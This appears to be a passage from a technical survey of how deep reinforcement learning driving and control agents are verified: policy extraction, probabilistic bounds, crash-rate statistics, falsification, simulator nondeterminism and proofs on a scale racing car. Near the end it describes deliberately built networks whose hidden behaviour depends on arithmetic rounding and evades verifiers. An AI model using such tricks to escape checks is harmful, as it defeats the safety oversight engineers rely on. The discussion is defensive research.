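Training on a grid doesn't help an engineer who already has a trained network. Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, converted trained DQN and DDPG networks into tables with one action per cell. They ran each network on five random states per cell. For a DQN, the cell gets the action that the network chose at least four times out of five. If there is no such action, the method draws again. For a DDPG agent, the cell gets the average of the five outputs.

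With this method, they proved that a four-car platoon never collides, however long it drives. The cars could reach only 9,721 cells, and the proof took 154 s. The proof covers a single starting cell, 0.01 wide in each of the seven variables. In 500 test episodes per task, the tables earned rewards similar to those of the networks they came from.

However, the proof applies to cars driven by the table, and five samples reveal little about what the network does in the rest of a cell. Suppose a DQN brakes in 90% of a cell and accelerates in the other 10%. The first five samples then label the cell "brake" with a probability of about 92%, and the model checking leaves out the part where the network accelerates. The paper calls its results sound for the original control system, but that is true only if the table is in control. A year earlier, Jin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this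 paper, had listed among the limitations of extraction that the resulting policy may not match its source network.

### Bounds on the probability of failure

A finite model can also account for everything the network might do. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) built such models for DQN agents with three layers of 64 units. Their method splits each region of states into pieces until the network provably chooses the same action throughout each piece. It then calculates a box of possible next states for each piece and repeats the process on that box.

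They also included faults, such as a 20% chance that the system carries out a command twice. The model therefore contains two kinds of uncertainty. The faults have known probabilities, but the model does not record exactly where in a region the system is. The model checker assumes the worst position each time, which gives an upper bound:

P(failure within k steps from state s) ≤ P_max(failure within k steps from the region containing s)

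Suppose a car has three chances to brake before it reaches an obstacle, and each braking command fails with 10% probability. If the car starts at the far end of a region, it stops in time if two commands work, but if it starts at the near end, it needs all three.

| Starting point | True probability of a collision | Bound for the whole region |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Far end | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| Near end | 27.1% | 27.1% |

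The bound is correct for both starting points, but it is almost ten times too high for the far end. It proves that the whole region is acceptable if the limit is 30%, but with a limit of 5% it can't show that the far end is safe enough, even though it is. A low bound is therefore a guarantee, but a high bound may result from either a dangerous agent or a coarse model. Splitting the region can show which is the cause, and Bacci and Parker did this repeatedly for regions whose bounds were too high. A bound can exceed the true probability even at the worst starting point, because the model checker may combine unfavourable positions that no single run passes through.

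The tests used a pendulum and a cartpole and covered seven time steps. The pendulum model had up to 225,000 states, and the calculation took about 50 minutes. For some starting regions, the upper bound on the probability of failure was zero, so the agent cannot fail from there within seven steps, even with the faults. The emergency-braking agent trained in CARLA makes fifteen decisions a second, so for it seven steps would last less than half a second.

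PPO agents add another source of chance if their actions stay random after training. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, calculated exact probabilities for such agents in small game worlds that are finite from the start. Their method runs the network in every state the agent can reach and combines its action probabilities with those of the game. If the agent moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, that route contributes 0.06 to the probability of reaching the state. The method works with a network of any size and does not over-approximate, but it needs discrete states and an agent without memory.

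Gross and Spieker compared these results with those for a simplified version of each agent, which always takes the most probable action:

| Game and event | Simplified agent | Actual agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Freeway*: crosses the road safely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| *Avoidance*: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| *Crazy Climber*: ever collides with a falling object | 0.00 | 1.00 |

### When a proof about a copy is enough

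In *Crazy Climber*, the copy and the original use the same network and differ only in whether their actions are random. The copy never collides, but the original is certain to collide eventually, so a proof that the copy is safe would be badly misleading about the original.

The contrast is probably less dramatic than it looks, because the property has no time limit. An agent with a 0.1% risk of collision at every step also eventually collides with probability 1, though on average only after 1,000 steps. But the lack of a time limit also strengthens the objection to copies, since even rare differences between two agents can reverse the verification result.

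A proof about a copy can carry over to the network if the difference between their outputs is limited. Suppose engineers have proved that the copy's brake value is at least 0.8 at every gap below 20 m. If the network's output is always within 0.05 of the copy's at those gaps, its brake value is at least 0.75. For a proof about whole runs to carry over, the copy must stay safe even with an error of this size at every step. Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for the mountain car allows disturbances of up to a quarter of the engine's full force, so it would also cover any other controller whose force always stays within that distance of their network's.

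None of the studies that extracted a program or table provides such a limit. Verma and colleagues' search reduces the total difference between the program and the network over recorded situations, which allows large differences elsewhere. Even on the training track, Aalborg, the standard deviation of the steering commands was 0.90 for the network and 0.25 for the program. A proof that the program steers smoothly is therefore no reason to expect the same of the network.

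To find a limit that holds for all inputs, a verifier still has to analyse the network. This is easier than a closed-loop proof because it concerns only single decisions. But if a DQN's choice changes inside a cell, a table with one action for that cell cannot match it, and the proof has to allow for both actions.

Engineers can avoid this problem by putting the copy in the car. The network is then used only to produce the copy, and the proof covers the controller that drives. This works well for Verma and colleagues' programs and for the extracted tables, and in *Crazy Climber* the copy would even be the safer choice. *Trainify* doesn't need a separate copy, because the network that the model checker examines is also the one that drives, provided the car uses the same grid.

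The copy may perform worse than the network. Verma and colleagues also tried their method on standard control tasks, with a relative of DQN as the teacher. On cartpole, where an average score of 195 counts as solving the task, the network scored 198 and the best program scored 183. On mountain car, the program scored −108, just passing the threshold of −110, while the network scored −85.

On a public road, giving up some speed for provable behaviour could be worthwhile. But the TORCS programs work from the car's track position and engine speed, and do not account for other vehicles. A program that replaced one of the large self-play policies would also have to merge, give way and respond to drivers who break the rules, and it is doubtful that anyone could write such a program in a few lines.

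## What simulated runs and simulated proofs say about driving

When an agent is too large for a proof, engineers can still run it on thousands of simulated routes and count the crashes. Even if they count none, the agent may crash occasionally, and the number of runs determines how high its crash rate could plausibly be.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose an agent crashes with probability p in each run, independently of all other runs. The probability of n clean runs in a row is

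(1 − p)ⁿ

The bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true crash rate were higher than this bound, the probability of at least one crash would have been more than 95%. For large n, the bound is close to 3/n.

| Clean runs | Crash rate could still be as high as |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
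| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Ten simulated runs without a crash are weak evidence that a driving agent is safe, since an agent that crashes in a quarter of its runs still has about a 6% chance of completing ten without a crash. Showing that the crash rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs with no crashes, or about 47,400 if one of them ends in a crash.

If crashes are common enough to estimate their rate directly, a different rule applies. *RECREG* (2026), which presents a shielding method, uses a standard version of it. To estimate a probability to within ±e, with a chance of at most δ of being further off, one needs

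m ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2e²

runs. For an error of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, that is 738 runs. For an error of 0.01 percentage points, it is 184 million, because the rule has to work for any rate, including 50%. For rare crashes, a long clean record is much cheaper evidence. *RECREG* draws its runs from a transition model estimated from data, so any error in that model comes on top of the sampling error.

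### Which runs count

These bounds hold only if every run is an independent draw from the same population of drives. The ten pre-crash scenarios that Gangopadhyay and colleagues used do not meet this condition, because people chose them. If an agent passed all ten, even the weak bound of 25.9% would not follow. An agent that always hits cyclists, for example, passes any list of scenarios without cyclists. Chosen scenarios are good for finding faults that someone has thought of, but they cannot be used to estimate a crash rate.

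Repeating a scenario does not help much either. A trained DQN or DDPG agent is a fixed function, so in a perfectly repeatable simulator, every run of the same scenario gives the same result.

Sakano and colleagues recorded 100 racing runs with the track, the goal and all other conditions fixed, so the runs differ only because the PPO policy picks its actions at random. If all 100 runs had satisfied a rule, the violation rate on that track would be below 3% at 95% confidence, but that bound would not apply to a different track. They also report the lowest robustness value among the runs as a measure of the worst case, but another run could score lower.

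The agent also has to stay the same. If engineers retrain it after a crash, they have to restart the count from zero, because the earlier runs tested a different network. If they retrain it until it passes every drive in a fixed test set, it may have learned those particular drives, and the set no longer works as a random sample.

### Statistical model checking of a DDPG driver

Statistical model checking automates this kind of sampling. A tool simulates a model many times, checks each run against a temporal-logic formula and estimates the probability that the formula holds.

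Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior Safety Decision-Making Based on Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, trained a DDPG agent in CARLA to change lanes on a motorway with three other vehicles. They built a separate model for the check in the tool UPPAAL. In this model, the car drives normally, prepares to overtake, or overtakes on the left or right, and the other vehicles change speed but never leave their lanes. For one property, UPPAAL ran 382 simulations and returned a probability between 0.607 and 0.705.

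The paper gives the confidence level as 0.66, which is probably a slip, since 0.66 is the middle of the interval. The interval's width fits a 95% confidence level for about 251 successes in 382 runs. An interval at 66% confidence would be half as wide.

A more serious problem is the property itself. Zhu and colleagues describe it as the probability that the car is safe when the vehicle ahead is more than 100 m away. The formula they checked is

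◇ (distance > 100)

within 100 time units, which only requires the gap to exceed 100 m at some moment. A car that keeps a steady gap of 90 m violates it, while a car that drops back to 101 m and crashes later satisfies it. The result is therefore not a safety rate. The paper also does not explain how the trained network's decisions enter the UPPAAL model, so the 382 runs may say more about the hand-built model than about the DDPG agent.

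### Searching for failures

Random runs seldom find a rare failure, so falsification tools steer the search toward one. In *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Nair and Althoff did this for two types of agent that follow a vehicle along a straight lane, one for emergency braking and one for adaptive cruise control. They trained both with PPO.

The search varies the starting position and speed of the vehicle ahead and its acceleration over time. It simulates a batch of random candidates and computes each one's robustness value, which measures how close the run came to a collision or to driving backward. It then keeps the worst candidates, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats the process.

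Wang and colleagues used the failures they found as training material. After 200,000 ordinary training steps, the search regularly supplied ten new ways for the vehicle ahead to behave. For comparison, they trained other agents against a second network that learned to lower the agent's reward. They then tested all agents in 28,037 separate scenarios, in which the vehicle ahead followed accelerations recorded on German motorways. Each figure is an average over ten agents:

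| Training | Collisions, emergency braking | Collisions, cruise control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 4.59% | 0.24% |
| Against a second network | 2.70% | 0.17% |
| With failures from the search | 0.015% | 0 |

The agents could have avoided these crashes, because every scenario started with enough room to do so. Training on failures reduced the braking agent's collision rate by a factor of about 300, but the agent still crashed in about four of 28,037 scenarios.

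The cruise-control agents had no collisions, which puts each agent's crash rate below about 1 in 9,400 at 95% confidence. That bound applies to a narrow kind of traffic. Wang and colleagues left out vehicles that changed lanes, and because many recordings were short, they used ten seconds of each, followed by the same ten seconds in reverse.

The search alone could not have provided this bound. It looks for crashes, so crashes are much more common among its candidates than in normal traffic. Finding no crashes would not give a bound either, because the candidates are not independent draws.

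### Equations in place of CARLA

A proof covers infinitely many runs, but only of equations. Tran and colleagues proved their emergency-braking result for a linear model and an 80-neuron network for the brakes that together replaced CARLA. To check this substitute, they rebuilt the control loop in Simulink, a tool for simulating equations, and plotted its run with CARLA's. They judged the match very good but did not report the largest difference.

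Some differences are harmless. The model calculates how far the car travels in each step from its speed at the start of the step, although a braking car slows down during the step. Under full braking, this overestimates the distance by about 3 cm per step, or 0.8 m over a full stop from 25 m/s, so the real gap is larger than the calculated one.

A small error in the predicted braking force can be dangerous. In the run Tran and colleagues show, the car travelled 95.4 m and stopped 1.88 m from the obstacle. If its brakes were 2% weaker than the 80-neuron network predicted, the same brake commands would carry it at least 1.9 m further, into the obstacle. The agent observes the gap and might brake harder to compensate, but a proof about the original equations does not cover a car with weaker brakes.

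Engineers can build such errors into the proof. Instead of

v ← v + u/15

the model would use

v ← v + (u + e)/15

and the verifier would have to prove safety for every error e between −E and E. The result would then also hold for CARLA, provided the difference in acceleration never exceeded E and the rest of the model was accurate. The reachable sets would grow faster, so the proof would be harder to complete. The value of E would also have to come from somewhere. If engineers measure it in test runs, the proof again rests on a sample, with the limits described above.

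### Identical runs with different results

Comparing a model with CARLA is harder if CARLA sometimes gives different results for the same scenario. In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) compared the positions of vehicles and pedestrians across repeated runs of identical scenarios. Under certain conditions, the positions deviated from their average by up to 59 cm. Chance and colleagues consider a deviation of 1 cm acceptable for verification in town traffic. CARLA met this limit only when the computer ran at no more than 75% of its capacity and the simulation ended as soon as vehicles collided.

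CARLA is built on Unreal Engine, a game engine designed for smooth play rather than exact repetition. In such engines, the length of a time step may depend on how long the computer took to draw the previous frame, and the operating system may run parallel tasks in a different order each time. According to Chance and colleagues, rounding alone does not make runs differ, since the same program on the same hardware makes the same rounding errors if it performs its calculations in the same order.

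A deviation of 59 cm can turn a near miss into a collision, so engineers who find a crash may be unable to reproduce it, which makes the fault hard to locate. The deviation also limits comparisons like the one for the braking model, because a single CARLA run cannot confirm that a model's error is smaller than the variation between CARLA runs.

Random variation between runs would be acceptable for estimating a crash rate if it resembled the variation on real roads, but here it depends on how busy the computer is. The figures are from 2021, so anyone using a current version of the simulator would have to measure the variation again, and Chance and colleagues provide a step-by-step method. A perfectly repeatable simulator could still be unrealistic, since it could produce the same wrong braking distance every time.

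### A racing car with proved controllers

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, put controllers with completed proofs into a real one-tenth-scale racing car, the F1/10. It drove through a corridor with right-angled turns at constant throttle, which limited its speed to about 2.4 m/s. Using only lidar, a network steered ten times a second, by up to 15 degrees in either direction.

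The lidar on this car sends out 1,081 rays and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. To keep the proofs manageable, Ivanov and colleagues gave their networks only 21, 41 or 61 of those rays.

The proof needed two sets of equations, one for the car's motion and one for the lidar. The lidar equations calculate each ray's length from the car's position, its heading and the walls. For a wall at distance d and a ray at an angle φ from the shortest line to the wall, the length is

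d / cos φ

A ray's length is sensitive to small errors in its angle when the ray runs almost parallel to the wall. With the wall 0.5 m away, turning the ray from 80 to 81 degrees off the perpendicular lengthens it from 2.88 to 3.20 m. Near a corner, a small change in heading can also change which wall a ray hits, so the verifier has to follow each possibility separately.

Ivanov and colleagues trained the networks with DDPG and with TD3, a later variant that uses two critics to make training more stable. The reward was 10 points for each step without a crash and −100 for a crash. They also added a small penalty for steering outside the turns to encourage smooth driving, partly because smooth controllers are easier to verify.

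Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during a seven-second drive through one turn, starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the corridor. The tool Verisig could not handle the whole range at once, so they divided it into parts 0.5 cm wide, and into smaller ones if the proof failed. They gave up if parts of 0.1 cm still took more than ten hours.

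| Algorithm | Units per layer (two layers) | Rays | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPG | 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 controllers proved |
| DDPG | 128 | 21 | 0 of 3 proved |
| TD3 | 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 proved |
| TD3 | 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 proved; the tool crashed on the third |
| TD3 | 64 | 41 | proved for 98 of 100 parts of the starting range |
| TD3 | 128 | 41 | not finished |
| TD3 | 64 | 61 | not finished |
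| TD3 | 128 | 61 | not finished |

The limit was therefore about 40 rays, less than 4% of a full scan. For each of the two proved DDPG controllers, the 100 parts took about 69 minutes each on average, or almost five days of computing in total, though they could run in parallel. Only about a tenth of the verification time was spent on the network. Most of the rest was spent on modelling the car and the lidar, so a faster network verifier alone would have made little difference.

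### The same controllers in a real corridor

Ivanov and colleagues then let each of the twelve controllers with 21 rays drive ten times through a real corridor with the same dimensions. Some of its surfaces were reflective, and when a ray bounces off such a surface, the lidar reports open space where there is a wall. They ran one series with most of these surfaces covered and another with them uncovered. A run was safe if the car did not hit a wall.

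| Controller | Proof | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 1 | yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 2 | yes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 3 | no | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 1 | no | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 2 | no | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 3 | no | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
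| TD3, 64 units, no. 1 | yes | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 2 | yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 3 | yes | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 1 | yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 2 | yes | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 3 | no | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

In the uncovered corridor, the two DDPG controllers with proofs crashed in 18 of 20 runs, while two DDPG controllers without proofs each finished eight of ten. The crashes do not refute the proofs, because the equations model every ray as ending at a wall and so do not cover a reflected ray that registers as open space.

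The five proved TD3 controllers each finished nine of ten runs, but so did the TD3 controller without a proof, so the proof probably doesn't explain the result. The training algorithm made the larger difference, with 54 safe runs out of 60 for TD3 and 22 out of 60 for DDPG.

In the covered corridor, controllers with a proof finished 64 of 70 runs (91%), and those without one finished 45 of 50 (90%). These figures do not support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe driving there. Covering the surfaces made the corridor more like the model, which helped the DDPG controllers whether or not they had a proof. Even with a close match to the model, the controllers with a proof crashed six times. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the crashes in this series to lidar faults that they could not eliminate.

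The samples are also small. One crash in ten runs is compatible with a crash rate of up to 39% at 95% confidence, which is too uncertain to call the TD3 controllers safe. The results do not show that proofs are useless or that proved DDPG controllers tend to be worse, since there were only six DDPG networks and chance in training could explain the pattern.

The tool proved the TD3 controllers with parts of 0.5 cm, but needed parts of 0.2 cm for the two DDPG controllers it could prove. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs smaller parts may be more sensitive to changes in its input. This fits those two DDPG controllers, but not the two that finished eight runs even though the tool could not prove them.

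Once the cause was known, Ivanov and colleagues could reproduce the problem in simulation by making five rays near the corner fail at random. In these runs, DDPG controller no. 1 with 64 units, which had never finished safely in the uncovered corridor, drove safely 24% of the time, and two TD3 controllers did so 75% and 83% of the time. Training with such faults did not produce a robust controller with any algorithm they tried.

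### Proofs that include sensor faults

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) used the recordings of these drives to add the lidar faults to the equations. They estimated the car's positions in 115 of the real runs and compared each lidar scan with the one the equations predicted. They used the differences to train a network to predict which rays fail at a given position. The new model sets those rays to the lidar's maximum range, the reading a reflection would produce.

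They also trained a second network, a denoiser, that cleans faulty scans before they reach the controller. With the denoiser in place, they proved that one of the TD3 controllers gets through the turn safely despite the modelled faults. This took 8,236 proofs averaging about three hours each, or 2.8 years of computing time in total, though the proofs could run in parallel on their 95-core server.

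The guarantee now depends on how well the fault model matches real faults. The version used in the proof predicted every ray correctly in 87% of scans, and those were scans it had been trained on, because Waite and colleagues had too few recordings to set any aside for testing. They also compared crash rates with the real runs, without the denoiser:

| Controller | Safe in the real corridor | Safe with the fault model |
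| --- | --- | --- |
| DDPG, 64 units, no. 3 | 80% | 88% |
| TD3, 64 units, no. 2 | 90% | 92% |
| TD3, 128 units, no. 2 | 90% | 98% |
| DDPG, 128 units, no. 3 | 0% | 29% |

The model ranks the controllers roughly correctly, but it overestimates the performance of all four, especially the one that always crashed. The proof is for the second controller in the table, which had already finished nine of ten real runs. Waite and colleagues did not test that controller with the denoiser on the car, so it is unknown whether the combination would have prevented the remaining crashes.

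They used a similar approach to prove that a mountain car, which sees its position in a greyscale image of 20 by 30 pixels, reaches the hilltop under a range of blur and contrast. These disturbances change gradually, so they are easier to model than lidar rays, which either return or do not. Images from a driving camera are far larger and can contain glare, dirt and objects that no one has modelled.

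### Rounding in the verifier and in the car

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but the car's computer rounds after almost every operation. In 32-bit arithmetic,

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0

because 2²⁴ + 1 needs one more digit than the format has, and the computer drops it. In 64-bit arithmetic, the result is 1. The order of the operations matters as well, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

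A verifier can make such errors itself. Some complete verifiers pass the problem to a general optimisation program that calculates with rounded numbers. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021) exploited the numerical weaknesses of one such program. A verifier that returns "safe" because of a rounding error is unsound, even if its method is sound in theory. Verifiers based on bounds can avoid this by always rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up.

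However, *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that even when a verifier correctly bounds a network's exact output, the deployed network can produce a value outside those bounds. The deployed output depends on the number format and on the order of additions, which can change from run to run when a graphics processor works in parallel. Verifying with exact arithmetic does not help, because the computer in the car does not use it.

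Suppose someone adds the expression 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ to a driving agent's score for braking. Without it, braking scores 0.2 and keeping speed scores 0.7. An exact verifier calculates 1.2 for braking and proves that the agent brakes, but the car's 32-bit computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, so braking still scores 0.2 and the agent keeps its speed. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour of this kind, triggered by the precision or order of the calculations, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

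Such networks arise only when someone designs them on purpose. In an ordinary small network, the rounding error of a single 32-bit operation is less than one ten-millionth of the result, so a proof that braking wins by at least 0.05 normally leaves plenty of room for rounding. A proof that braking wins, with no minimum margin, could fail in the car. Engineers who trained the network themselves can therefore require a minimum margin. A margin does not protect them if the weights come from a supplier they do not trust, as shown by the example, where braking wins by 0.5 in the exact calculation.

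In that case the proof has to cover the calculation as the car performs it. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as one way to do this. Interval bounds can also work if the car and the verifier use the same fixed number format and order of operations. Test runs on the car's own computer already include its rounding, but a hidden behaviour that depends on the order of additions may not appear until the software or hardware changes.
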